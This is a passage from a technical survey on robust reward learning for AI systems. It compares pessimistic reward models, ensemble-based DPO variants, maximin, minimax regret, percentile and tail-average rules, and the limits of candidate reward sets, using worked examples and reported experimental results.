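If people's choices support a response's high score, lowering that score makes the predictions worse, so it tends to stay high. A response that is overrated only because the data contain nothing like it can lose its high score with little increase in prediction error. The prediction error serves the same purpose as the limit on likelihood in Zhan and colleagues' candidate set, except that a reward that fits badly is penalised instead of excluded. Best-of-n selection simplifies the search because no other way of picking from the same responses gives a higher value under r.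 The algorithm therefore doesn't need to train a new language model each time the reward changes.

Xu and colleagues give a bound on how far best-of-n selection with the final reward model can fall short of any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and it assumes that the network can represent the true reward.

However, PET chooses the reward first and then looks for the best policy under it, which is value-centred pessimism rather than maximin. In the earlier example, two candidates disagreed completely about x and y, but a third action was worth 0.99 under both. PET's objective would rate these candidates equally, and a policy trained on either would gamble on x or y. An even blend of the two would score lower than either and make the third action best, so the result depends on whether the network can represent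 such blends.

The experiments used language models with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The judge, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with one written by a person. This table gives the share of comparisons the model won after PPO, with its KL divergence from the reference model in brackets:

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
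| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

These results support the claim that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary, at least for this task. Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table, even though the language model had moved far from the reference. But that result was only 0.6 points better than the usual method, which combines an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Combining the pessimistic reward model with the penalty gave a win rate about 4 points lower than the usual method.

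The gain was clearer for best-of-n selection, which has no explicit KL penalty. The pessimistic reward model raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 responses, and by 2.6 to 9.8 points for the other values of n. The language model trained with PPO and no KL penalty won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons with each of six alternatives, including the starting model.

A second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the training data also evaluated the results, so its score was the true reward. PET with PPO scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best alternative. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on a few tasks.

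### Taking the minimum over language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the policy that best balances a reward r against a KL penalty of strength β:

r(response) = β log( π(response) / π_ref(response) ) + a constant for the prompt

In DPO, making a response more probable implies a higher reward for it. Training adjusts the probabilities until the implied rewards predict people's choices. Like any method that relies on a single estimate, DPO can over-optimise.

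*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* combines DPO with the worst-case rule in a method called PEPO. The method splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one language model on each. The models share a frozen network and differ only in small added components, so the ensemble takes little extra memory. PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, after the baseline correction described earlier.

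Suppose two models assign probabilities to three possible responses, and the baseline correction is the same for both:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Average | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Minimum | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Minimum, rescaled to add up to 100% | 11% | 67% | 22% |

The average is nearly the same for each response, whereas the minimum is highest for B, to which both models give a fairly high probability. The program can't add up the minimum over every possible text, so it draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability. It accepts 45% of its draws in this example, and would accept fewer if the models agreed less. A faster version takes the minimum separately for each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces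 at each step.

The main experiments trained models with seven or eight billion parameters and compared their answers to 805 prompts with those of the starting models. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while the token version of PEPO levelled off if L was large enough. This table gives each method's best win rate, alongside two other forms of DPO designed to prevent over-optimisation:

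| Starting model | PEPO | DPO with a χ² penalty | DPO with imitation of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The other two methods rely on knowing which model produced the responses in the data. Here the responses came from a mixture of other models, including GPT-4, so a response could be rare for the starting model but common in the data. A penalty on distance from the starting model treats such a response as uncertain, even though people may have compared many like it. PEPO avoids this mistake because it checks whether models trained on different parts of the data agree. Its advantage should be smaller when the starting model wrote the responses.

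The extra caution has drawbacks. Each model trains on only part of the data, so increasing L too far lowered the win rate for Mistral and for a third model, Zephyr. The exact minimum also became impractical as training continued. The models agreed so rarely that the program kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and an evaluation took about 80 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for the token version. A milder rule, which subtracts a small multiple of the standard deviation from the average probability, cut this to about four hours. PEPO also produces a collection of models rather than a single network, so it suits only the last stage of training.

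PEPO has a guarantee for problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, but the guarantee requires many more models than the experiments used. In a test problem with one prompt and 20 responses, it requires 32 models at 95% confidence, whereas three models worked best in practice.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

Best-of-n selection can also use the ellipsoid penalty directly. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, choose the response with the highest value of

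r̂ − q √(φᵀS²φ / n)

where r̂ is the estimated reward, φ is the list of the response's features, S² measures the uncertainty in their weights, n is the number of human comparisons and q sets the level of confidence. This worst-case reward is also the lower end of a confidence interval for the response's true reward.

When estimating S², Liu and colleagues allow for some people judging more reliably than others. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor that depends on the rater's profile, including age, education and familiarity with language models. Estimating this factor widens the intervals. They still assume that everyone is judging the same true reward.

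They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons by 1,500 people, using 2,048 features from a pretrained language model. Mistral-7B then wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. The judge was Eurus-RM-7B, a separate reward model whose scores correlate strongly with human preferences. The table gives its average score for the answers chosen from different numbers of responses:

| Number of responses | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
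|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound improved the score by 0.7% to 2.2%. It did better in 17 of 20 comparisons and slightly worse in the other three, across these tests and others that added a penalty for short answers or for distance from typical responses. Liu and colleagues report the scores without margins of error, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

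The lower bound did little to prevent over-optimisation. As the number of responses rose from 40 to 128, the score fell by about 17% under both rules. This may be because the penalty was similar for most responses, which would leave their ranking almost unchanged.

### When every response scores zero

All the difficulties described so far come from imperfect estimates or limited data. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) constructs a case in which taking the minimum candidate reward for each response fails even though the true reward is in the candidate set and the training labels are perfect.

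In this setting, every response is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. The training data label several responses to each of a finite number of prompts. The learner then sees several responses to a new prompt, at least one of them good, and must pick a good one. The pessimistic rule keeps every reward function that agrees with the labels and gives at least one of the new responses a reward of 1. It scores each new response by its lowest reward under these functions and picks one that scores 1.

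Maximising the worst-case reward sometimes works well. Suppose the possible responses to each prompt have a known order, and every candidate reward accepts all responses up to some unknown cut-off. Any candidate that accepts one of the new responses must also accept the earliest of them, so the earliest response has a minimum reward of 1 across those candidates and is certain to be good. A learner that had to guess the cut-off before seeing the responses could easily get it wrong.

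The counterexample has two possible responses to each prompt, A and B. Each candidate reward has one exceptional prompt. On every other prompt, A is good and B may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, B is good and A may be good or bad. Suppose the training labels haven't revealed which prompt is exceptional, and the learner receives both responses to a new prompt:

1. Some remaining candidates have their exception elsewhere. One of these makes A good and B bad on the new prompt.
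2. Other remaining candidates have their exception at the new prompt. One of these makes A bad and B good.
3. The lowest reward for A is therefore 0, from the second group, and the lowest reward for B is 0, from the first.

Both responses score 0, so the rule can't choose between them, although every candidate agrees that at least one is good.

Yet the problem is easy. A learner that always picks A can be wrong on only one prompt. If that prompt is common, the training data will probably include it, and the labels will show whether A is bad there. If it is rare, the mistake will seldom matter.

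Hanneke and colleagues replace the minimum with a tournament. The learner uses the training data to predict which of two responses is good when exactly one of them is. It then compares every pair of new responses and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose B of the new responses are bad, the rest are good, and the learner correctly predicts every pair with one of each. Each good response then has at least B wins, because it beats every bad one. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, which gives it at most B − 1 wins, so the winner must be good.

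They prove that learning is possible from a finite amount of data exactly when a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. This is the largest number of response pairs for which, whichever response in each pair is chosen as the winner, some candidate reward makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. In the counterexample the dimension is 1, because no candidate makes B the only good response on two different prompts.

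Applying maximin to whole policies avoids the counterexample. Suppose a designer knows how often each prompt occurs, and no prompt accounts for more than 1% of use. Always picking A is worth at least 0.99 under every candidate, so the maximin policy has a worst case at least that high. The bound holds because the opponent must choose one exceptional prompt for the whole policy, whereas taking the minimum separately for each response lets the opponent treat every new prompt as the exception.

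## Less severe rules: regret, tail averages and percentiles

Even when the opponent must pick one reward for the whole policy, a single candidate reward can determine maximin's choice, however improbable that candidate is. The economist John Harsanyi raised a similar objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, arguing that maximin "would lead to absurd decisions". Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Because the worst result of choosing Chicago is death, maximin picks the New York job, and would still pick it if flights were a thousand times safer.

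### Optimism, regret and Milnor's conditions

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), it appeared in a series of short notes for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The rule uses each policy's highest and lowest values over the candidate set:

choose the π that maximises α × (highest value) + (1 − α) × (lowest value)

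The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the designer's optimism, and α = 0 gives maximin. In the original delivery example, the shortcut scores 40 + 60α and the familiar route scores 50, so the robot takes the shortcut once α exceeds one sixth. With only two candidates, α has the same effect as a probability for r1. With more candidates, the rule still uses only each policy's highest and lowest values, so a policy worth 100 under nine candidates and 40 under the tenth scores the same as one worth 40 under nine and 100 under the tenth.

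Savage's minimax regret also looks at the worst case, but it judges each policy by its regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same reward:

choose the π that minimises max { V(best policy under r, r) − V(π, r) : r in R }

| Policy | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay put | 100 | 50 | 100 |

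The robot takes the shortcut, because its regret is then at most 10. If it can randomise, it takes the shortcut with probability 5/6 and the familiar route otherwise, which makes its expected regret 8.3 under both candidates. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951) by asking which reasonable-sounding conditions each one satisfies. Four of the conditions separate the rules clearly:

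| Condition | Average with equal odds | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a new policy leaves the ranking of the others alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a constant to every value under one candidate changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Listing a candidate twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mixture of two equally good policies is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

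No rule can satisfy the first three conditions if it also ignores the candidates' labels and prefers any policy that is better under every candidate. A designer therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

Maximin needs a baseline because it fails the second condition. Regret doesn't need one, because any constant added to a candidate reward function cancels out. But regret still requires the candidates to share a common scale. If we multiply r2 by 10, the shortcut's regret under r2 rises to 100 and the robot goes back to the familiar route.

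Regret fails the first condition. Suppose the robot could instead reseed the lawn, which delivers nothing and is worth 0 under r1 and 110 under r2. The worst regret is then 60 for the familiar route, 70 for the shortcut and 100 for reseeding. If the robot must pick a single policy, adding the option to reseed makes it switch from the shortcut to the familiar route, even though it doesn't choose to reseed.

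Averaging with equal odds fails the third condition. If a designer's list contains r1 once and r2 six times, the shortcut's average falls to 48.6 and the robot takes the familiar route. This matters when the candidates are an ensemble of reward models, since several networks may be nearly identical.

### When severity is reasonable

Harsanyi's traveller knows roughly how often planes crash. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such risks, which have numerical probabilities, from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* explains that Knight thought numerical probabilities did not apply when people lacked the relevant frequencies. A designer who asks whether an owner cares about the lawn may well lack such frequencies.

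Ellsberg devised a test of whether people treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* notes that maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret don't fit the pattern either. If the colours are the possible states, for instance, every bet has a worst case of $0, so maximin ranks them all equally.

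Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 that does fit. The decision-maker keeps a set of probability distributions and picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. In the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth $33, while a bet on black could be worth as little as $0. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67, while a bet on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33.

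They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose as if following this rule. The two most important axioms are that mixing both options with the same guaranteed result doesn't change which is better, and that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. The theorem shows that a person can be consistently cautious without having a single probability distribution, but it doesn't determine how large the set of distributions should be.

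Maximin reward learning is the special case in which that set contains every distribution over the candidates. Suppose the designer can't give r1 an exact probability but is sure that it is at least 20%. The shortcut's lowest expected value is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52, so the robot takes the shortcut. Maximin gives the same result when applied to a smaller candidate set, in which the weight on the lawn is at least −0.8. So some of the disagreement about maximin is about which blends of candidates belong in the set.

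The other defence concerns disastrous losses. Rawls recommended maximin only for choices where probabilities are very unreliable, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. A large enough loss also dominates an average, so severity alone doesn't justify maximin. But severe losses make the average very sensitive to probabilities. Suppose the shortcut could destroy something irreplaceable, so that its value under r2 is −10,000. A robot that averages takes the familiar route if r1 has probability 99% and the shortcut if r1 has probability 99.9%, and few designers could justify choosing one of those figures over the other.

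Irreversibility is another reason for caution. If a trampled lawn will grow back, a mistake does little harm, and the robot can learn from the owner's complaint and change its route. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, draw a similar contrast between a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road and a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner has much less reason for caution.

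### Regret and the choice of questions

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to agents with an uncertain reward. They point out that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. Whichever candidate is true, no other policy would have done better than the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's worst-case regret.

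Regret is harder to compute than worst-case value, because the opponent now chooses both a reward and a rival policy that does well under it. Regan and Boutilier build up a list of such pairs:

1. Find the policy with the smallest worst regret against the pairs on the list.
2. Find the reward and rival policy that give this policy its largest regret.
3. Add them to the list, and repeat until the largest regret is no worse than the list already implied.

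The first step is a linear program. The second needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so the exact method was practical only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values made the computation much faster, with an average error well under 10%.

Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard. Only policies that are best under some candidate can serve as the rival, and their algorithm lists all of them. These policies divide the candidate set into regions, with one policy best in each. The algorithm starts in one region, crosses each border to find the policy that is best on the other side, and continues until it has visited every region. Its running time is proportional to the number of these policies, which made it orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method,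 but that number can be enormous.

The extra work can be worthwhile when the agent can ask questions. Regan and Boutilier's agent asks whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number b. To choose the question, it multiplies the width of each reward's possible range by how often the current policy or its rival collects that reward. It then picks the reward with the largest product and sets b to the midpoint of that reward's range.

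The delivery example suggests why the rival matters. If the lawn's weight could be anything from −1 to 0, the maximin robot takes the familiar route, which never touches the lawn. If it weighted questions only by its own policy's visits, as the maximin version in these experiments did, it would never ask about the lawn. With regret, either the chosen policy or its rival crosses the lawn, so the robot asks whether the lawn's weight is at least −0.5. If the owner says yes, the shortcut is worth at least 70 and the robot can stop asking, although half the original range remains.

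In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the regret method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the total width of the reward ranges was still 67.8% of its original value. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly, because many of the questions were about rewards that didn't affect the decision.

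Regan and Boutilier also simulated two computer servers sharing resources, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. The regret method reduced both the worst regret and the true shortfall almost to zero within 200 questions. Its questions covered only 12% of the combinations, while the maximin version's covered about 68%.

The method that minimises regret should do well when regret is the measure. More surprisingly, it also achieved higher worst-case values than maximin in the random problems, except at the very beginning, because its questions removed the uncertainty that was holding the worst case down. However, the simulated users always answered correctly.

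### Regret and unexpected lava

Minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a loss of the same size, so it is a poor fit for some safety problems. Suppose Rob, the robot whose designer never thought about lava, can save 1 unit by crossing a cell of lava, and the weight on lava could be anywhere from −10 to 10. Crossing is then worth between −9 and 11, and the detour is worth 0.

Rob takes the detour under maximin but crosses the lava under minimax regret, because crossing could turn out at most 9 worse than the detour, while the detour could turn out 11 worse than crossing. If Rob can randomise, it still crosses 55% of the time. A designer who wants Rob to keep off the lava would have to limit how good lava could be, either by thinking about lava in advance or by assuming in general that unfamiliar things are rarely very good.

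### Percentiles

If the designer can give the candidates probabilities, the rule can ignore the most improbable bad cases. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study rules of this kind. The usual form is:

choose the π and y that maximise y, subject to P( V(π, r) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

The policy then has at least a 1 − δ chance of being worth y or more. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that if y is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or switch to another strategy before they deploy the policy.

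In the delivery example, suppose r1 has probability 0.9. With δ at 5%, the robot can't ignore r2, so the shortcut's guaranteed value is 40 and the robot takes the familiar route. With δ at 10%, the robot can ignore r2, so the shortcut's guaranteed value rises to 100. It would still be 100 if the shortcut were worth −10,000 under r2.

The percentile rule is NP-hard in general, but Delage and Mannor show that some forms are easy to solve. For example, if the reward weights are normally distributed around ŵ with covariance Σ, a policy with feature totals μ has the guaranteed value

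ŵ·μ − z √(μᵀΣμ)

where z is about 1.64 for a δ of 5%. This is the ellipsoid penalty with a smaller radius. With ten weights, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with probability 95% needs a radius of about 4.3, so its penalty is more than two and a half times as large. The larger ellipsoid protects every policy at once, while the percentile rule protects only the chosen one. If the probabilities are a correct posterior, they already take into account the data that the optimiser used, so the optimiser's curse does not undermine the guarantee. If the prior or the feedback model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile rule is neither fully Bayesian nor a bound on performance.

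### Averages over the worst tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the bad cases are. It is a policy's average value over the worst share t of the probability. With r1 at probability 0.9, the familiar route scores 50 whatever the value of t, and the shortcut scores as follows:

| Share of cases, δ or t | Shortcut's percentile value | Shortcut's average over the worst share |
|---|---|---|
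| 5% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 |
| 12% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 100 | 70 |
| 50% | 100 | 88 |

Once t exceeds 10%, the average includes some of the cases where r1 is true, and the shortcut scores 100 − 6/t. The robot switches to the shortcut when t passes 12%.

Like the entropic rule, CVaR can be described as a game against an opponent. The opponent may multiply any candidate's probability by at most 1/t, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. At t = 20%, the opponent can raise r2's probability from 10% to 50%, which gives the shortcut an average of 70. As t approaches 0, the opponent can put all the probability on one candidate, and the rule becomes maximin. CVaR is therefore an instance of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule in which the designer's probabilities determine the set of distributions.

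Brown and colleagues call maximin overly conservative but also warn that a policy concerned only with the worst tail can behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), combines the two measures:

choose the π that maximises λ × (mean value) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst share t)

The agent maximises the mean at λ = 1 and the tail average at λ = 0. For the delivery robot with t at 5%, the shortcut has a mean of 94 and a tail average of 40, so its score is 40 + 54λ. The robot takes the shortcut when λ is above about 0.19.

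To compute the tail average, BROIL uses N rewards r_i sampled from the posterior, each with probability p_i, and finds the number σ that maximises

σ − (1/t) × Σ p_i × max(0, σ − V(π, r_i))

The sum measures how far the policy falls below σ on average. The agent can choose σ and the policy together in one linear program, so the method runs in polynomial time.

The first test concerned a factory whose machines age through four stages. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while leaving a machine alone is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The agent that maximised the mean never replaced anything. The agent that considered only the worst 1% always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail average for a small loss in the mean. With 2,000 sampled rewards, however, the worst 1% is only 20 samples,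 so the result depends on how well the samples represent rare costs.

The second test used a small grid of white and red cells. One demonstration suggested that the expert preferred white, but it didn't show whether a shortcut through red was worth taking. With λ at 0, the agent took the shortcut when the method measured value itself, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the route around red was longer. When the method measured the gain over the demonstration, the agent avoided red completely. Tail averages therefore depend on the baseline, just as maximin does.

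BROIL achieved a better mean and a better tail average than two earlier methods, one of them a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game. But the test measured both over the same posterior that BROIL optimised, so it shows that BROIL achieves its own objective, not that the posterior was right. Maximin needs no posterior, but for a rule that uses one, a small change in the probabilities can change the decision. With t at 5%, the delivery robot takes the familiar route if r1 has probability 95% and the shortcut if it has probability 96%.

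### Regret against every possible expert

Sometimes the designer has records of what an expert did in states that the expert didn't reach in the normal course of the task. A teacher might demonstrate only the hardest moments. Apprenticeship methods that match the expert's feature totals can go wrong here, because the records don't show how often the expert would visit each state. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two such methods may fail to recover the expert's policy even when the records give the right action in every state.

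Their alternative considers every policy that the expert might have been following. These are the policies that take the recorded action in each recorded state and do anything at all elsewhere. The agent also takes the recorded actions, and chooses the rest of its policy to

minimise max { V(π′, r) − V(π, r) : π′ fits the records, r in R }

The comparison is with possible experts rather than with the best policy under each reward, so the expert need not be optimal.

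This version of regret is easy to compute when the set of rewards contains all weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Each corner of this set puts all the weight, positive or negative, on one feature, so k features give only 2k corners. The opponent always does best at a corner. The agent therefore solves one planning problem for each corner and then one linear program. The solution puts the agent's feature totals at the centre of the smallest equal-sided box that contains the totals of every possible expert.

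On a 40-by-40 grid, the linear-programming version of apprenticeship learning did very well when the records came from the expert's own journeys, but more data didn't reliably improve it when they came from states reached by random movement. ROIL worked well in both cases. But with few records, almost any policy could be the expert's, and ROIL was quite conservative. Dropping the rewards under which the recorded behaviour would have been far from optimal improved ROIL's performance significantly.

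Doko and colleagues also give an example where their rule fails. From the starting state, one action leads to a place that earns 1 at every step and the other to a place that earns −1 at every step. The records show the expert in the good place many times but never at the start. ROIL doesn't use how often each state appears in the records, so it has no data to guide the first action and chooses between the two actions with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, this random choice is worth 0 on average and the expert's choice is worth 9. The designer can fix this by keeping only experts whose feature totals are close to those in the records, but the method then again depends on how the recorded states were sampled.

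### Regret in language-model training

Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret to RLHF. They start with a set of probability distributions over reward functions, all within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned reward model. This distance measures how far rewards must move to turn one distribution into another. Since only the average reward affects a policy's value, the set reduces to a limit of δ, for each prompt, on the sum of the absolute errors in the reward model's scores over all possible responses.

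If the aim is to protect worst-case value, the opponent uses the whole of δ to lower the reward of the response that the policy gives most often. The worst-case value is therefore

(average score) − δ × (probability of the most likely response)

The penalty is the same whether the most likely response has the highest score or the lowest. The best policy divides its probability equally among some number of top responses, so it doesn't use the ranking within that group.

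For regret, the opponent uses δ to raise the reward of one response that the policy gives too rarely. Write s_i for the score of response i and π_i for its probability. The worst regret is

δ + (the largest s_i − δπ_i) − (average score)

Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2:

| Policy | A | B | C | Worst-case value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
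| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimax regret | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues compare the regret solution to filling a tank with water. To find the probability of each response below the top one, subtract a threshold, here 1.5, from its score and divide by δ. Responses below the threshold get nothing, and the top response gets whatever is left. B exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so it gets 25%, while C is below it and gets nothing. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability, until the policy is nearly uniform. The policy gives only the top response as δ shrinks to 0.

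If the model can choose its probabilities freely for each prompt, solving the problem separately for each prompt also solves it as a whole. But the opponent has a separate δ for each prompt, so it can introduce a new error on every one, as in the counterexample by Hanneke and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, the regret policy's true value is at least as high as the maximin policy's. This supports their claim that maximin is too pessimistic. But when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is best, so the policy that hedges less will do at least as well. The theorem doesn't cover a reward model that ranks a worthless response first, which is the error robust methods are meant to protect against.

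Training can't list every possible response, so the method turns the regret formula into a bonus. In the simplest version, the response with the largest s_i − δπ_i gets an extra reward of δ. If the model always writes A, s_i − δπ_i is 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. B gets the bonus, which raises its reward to 4, and training shifts probability towards it. When the model writes A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, the two are tied and the policy stops changing. The full method spreads the bonus smoothly over the 16 responses that the model samples for each prompt. It also increases δ as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable further away.

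The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The table shows each method's highest true reward during training, as an improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

| Method | Peak true reward |
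|---|---|
| Regret, with a spread-out bonus and growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO with no correction | 1.27 |
| PPO with no correction | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the whole bonus on one response | 1.17 |
| Ensemble mean minus its variance | 1.00 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Protecting worst-case value gave a lower peak than no protection. But the simplest regret method also did worse than plain GRPO, so the gain came from combining regret with the two refinements. Wang and colleagues tuned these refinements using the larger reward model. A developer without access to the true reward could not tune them this way or know when training had reached its peak. None of the methods included a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, so the experiment doesn't show whether regret improves on that penalty.

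The benefit also depended on the quality of the reward model. In the main experiment, the reward model agreed with the larger model on 85.7% of response pairs. With a reward model that agreed on only 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. With one that agreed on 95.2%, all the methods performed similarly, because there was little error left to protect against.

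## When the candidate set is wrong

Regret, percentile rules and tail averages all take the candidate rewards as given, just as maximin does, so none of them can guard against a reward that nobody put on the list. Maximin's guarantee rests on one condition. Let π̂ be the policy it chooses, R the candidate set and r* the true reward. If r* is in R, then

V(π̂, r*) ≥ min { V(π̂, r) : r in R }

The inequality holds because the minimum of a list can't exceed any number on the list, and V(π̂, r*) is on the list when r* is in R. Lazzati and Metelli use the same step to bound the loss of their robust method, and they assume outright that the true reward fits all the feedback. If r* is not in R, the inequality can fail by any amount.

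### How close is close enough

A designer will rarely write down exactly the right reward, but a near miss does limited harm. Suppose some candidate r′ differs from r* by at most δ for every state and action. The value of any policy under r′ then differs from its value under r* by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying every value by 1 − γ turns the discounted total into an average reward per step. After this normalisation, a policy's values under r′ and r* differ by at most δ. The chosen policy's value under r′ is at least its worst-case value, so its value under r* is at least that worst-case value minus δ.

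If the rule measures gains over a baseline policy, the loss can be 2δ, because the true reward may be δ lower wherever the chosen policy goes and δ higher wherever the baseline goes. Both errors reduce the gain.

Without normalisation, small errors add up across steps. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step can lower the guarantee by 10. A language model that gives a single response has only one step, so its guarantee falls by at most δ, or 2δ when measured against a baseline. But r′ must be close to r* everywhere, including on responses that nobody compared. A reward model with a small average error on its training data may not meet that condition.

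Two recent papers use allowances of this kind. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and explains that one can handle a richer reward by adding an approximation error and carrying it through to the final bound. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who acts on a reward slightly different from the true one. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the expert, apart from the usual statistical error. The result does not apply to experts who never act randomly.

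### A missing reward

Neither candidate in the delivery example has a term for noise. Suppose the familiar route passes the window of a neighbour who works nights, and the owner would subtract 250 for waking her.

| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 50 | 50 | −200 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin still chooses the familiar route and computes a guarantee of 50. Both candidates overstate that route's value by 250, but a designer who knew this would have included the neighbour in the candidate rewards. A robot that averaged over r1 and r2 would take the shortcut and do better. This would be luck, because the neighbour might have lived beside the lawn instead.

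Even a feature on the designer's list can go missing in practice. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues model the chance of a demonstration as proportional to

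exp( Σ β_i w_i φ_i )

where φ_i is the demonstration's total of feature i, w_i is that feature's true weight and β_i is how much attention the person paid to it. The demonstrations provide information only about the product β_i w_i. A product near zero fits a person who doesn't care about laptops and equally one who cares but wasn't attending. If the designer assumes full attention to everything, the candidate set will keep only weights near zero and may leave out the true one.

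Records of past behaviour raise a similar problem. A doctor may respond to something at the bedside that nobody entered in the patient's file. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards learned from such records may be misleading. They developed a method for estimating how much information the records might lack, and applied it to navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and data from intensive care.

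### Wrong assumptions about the person

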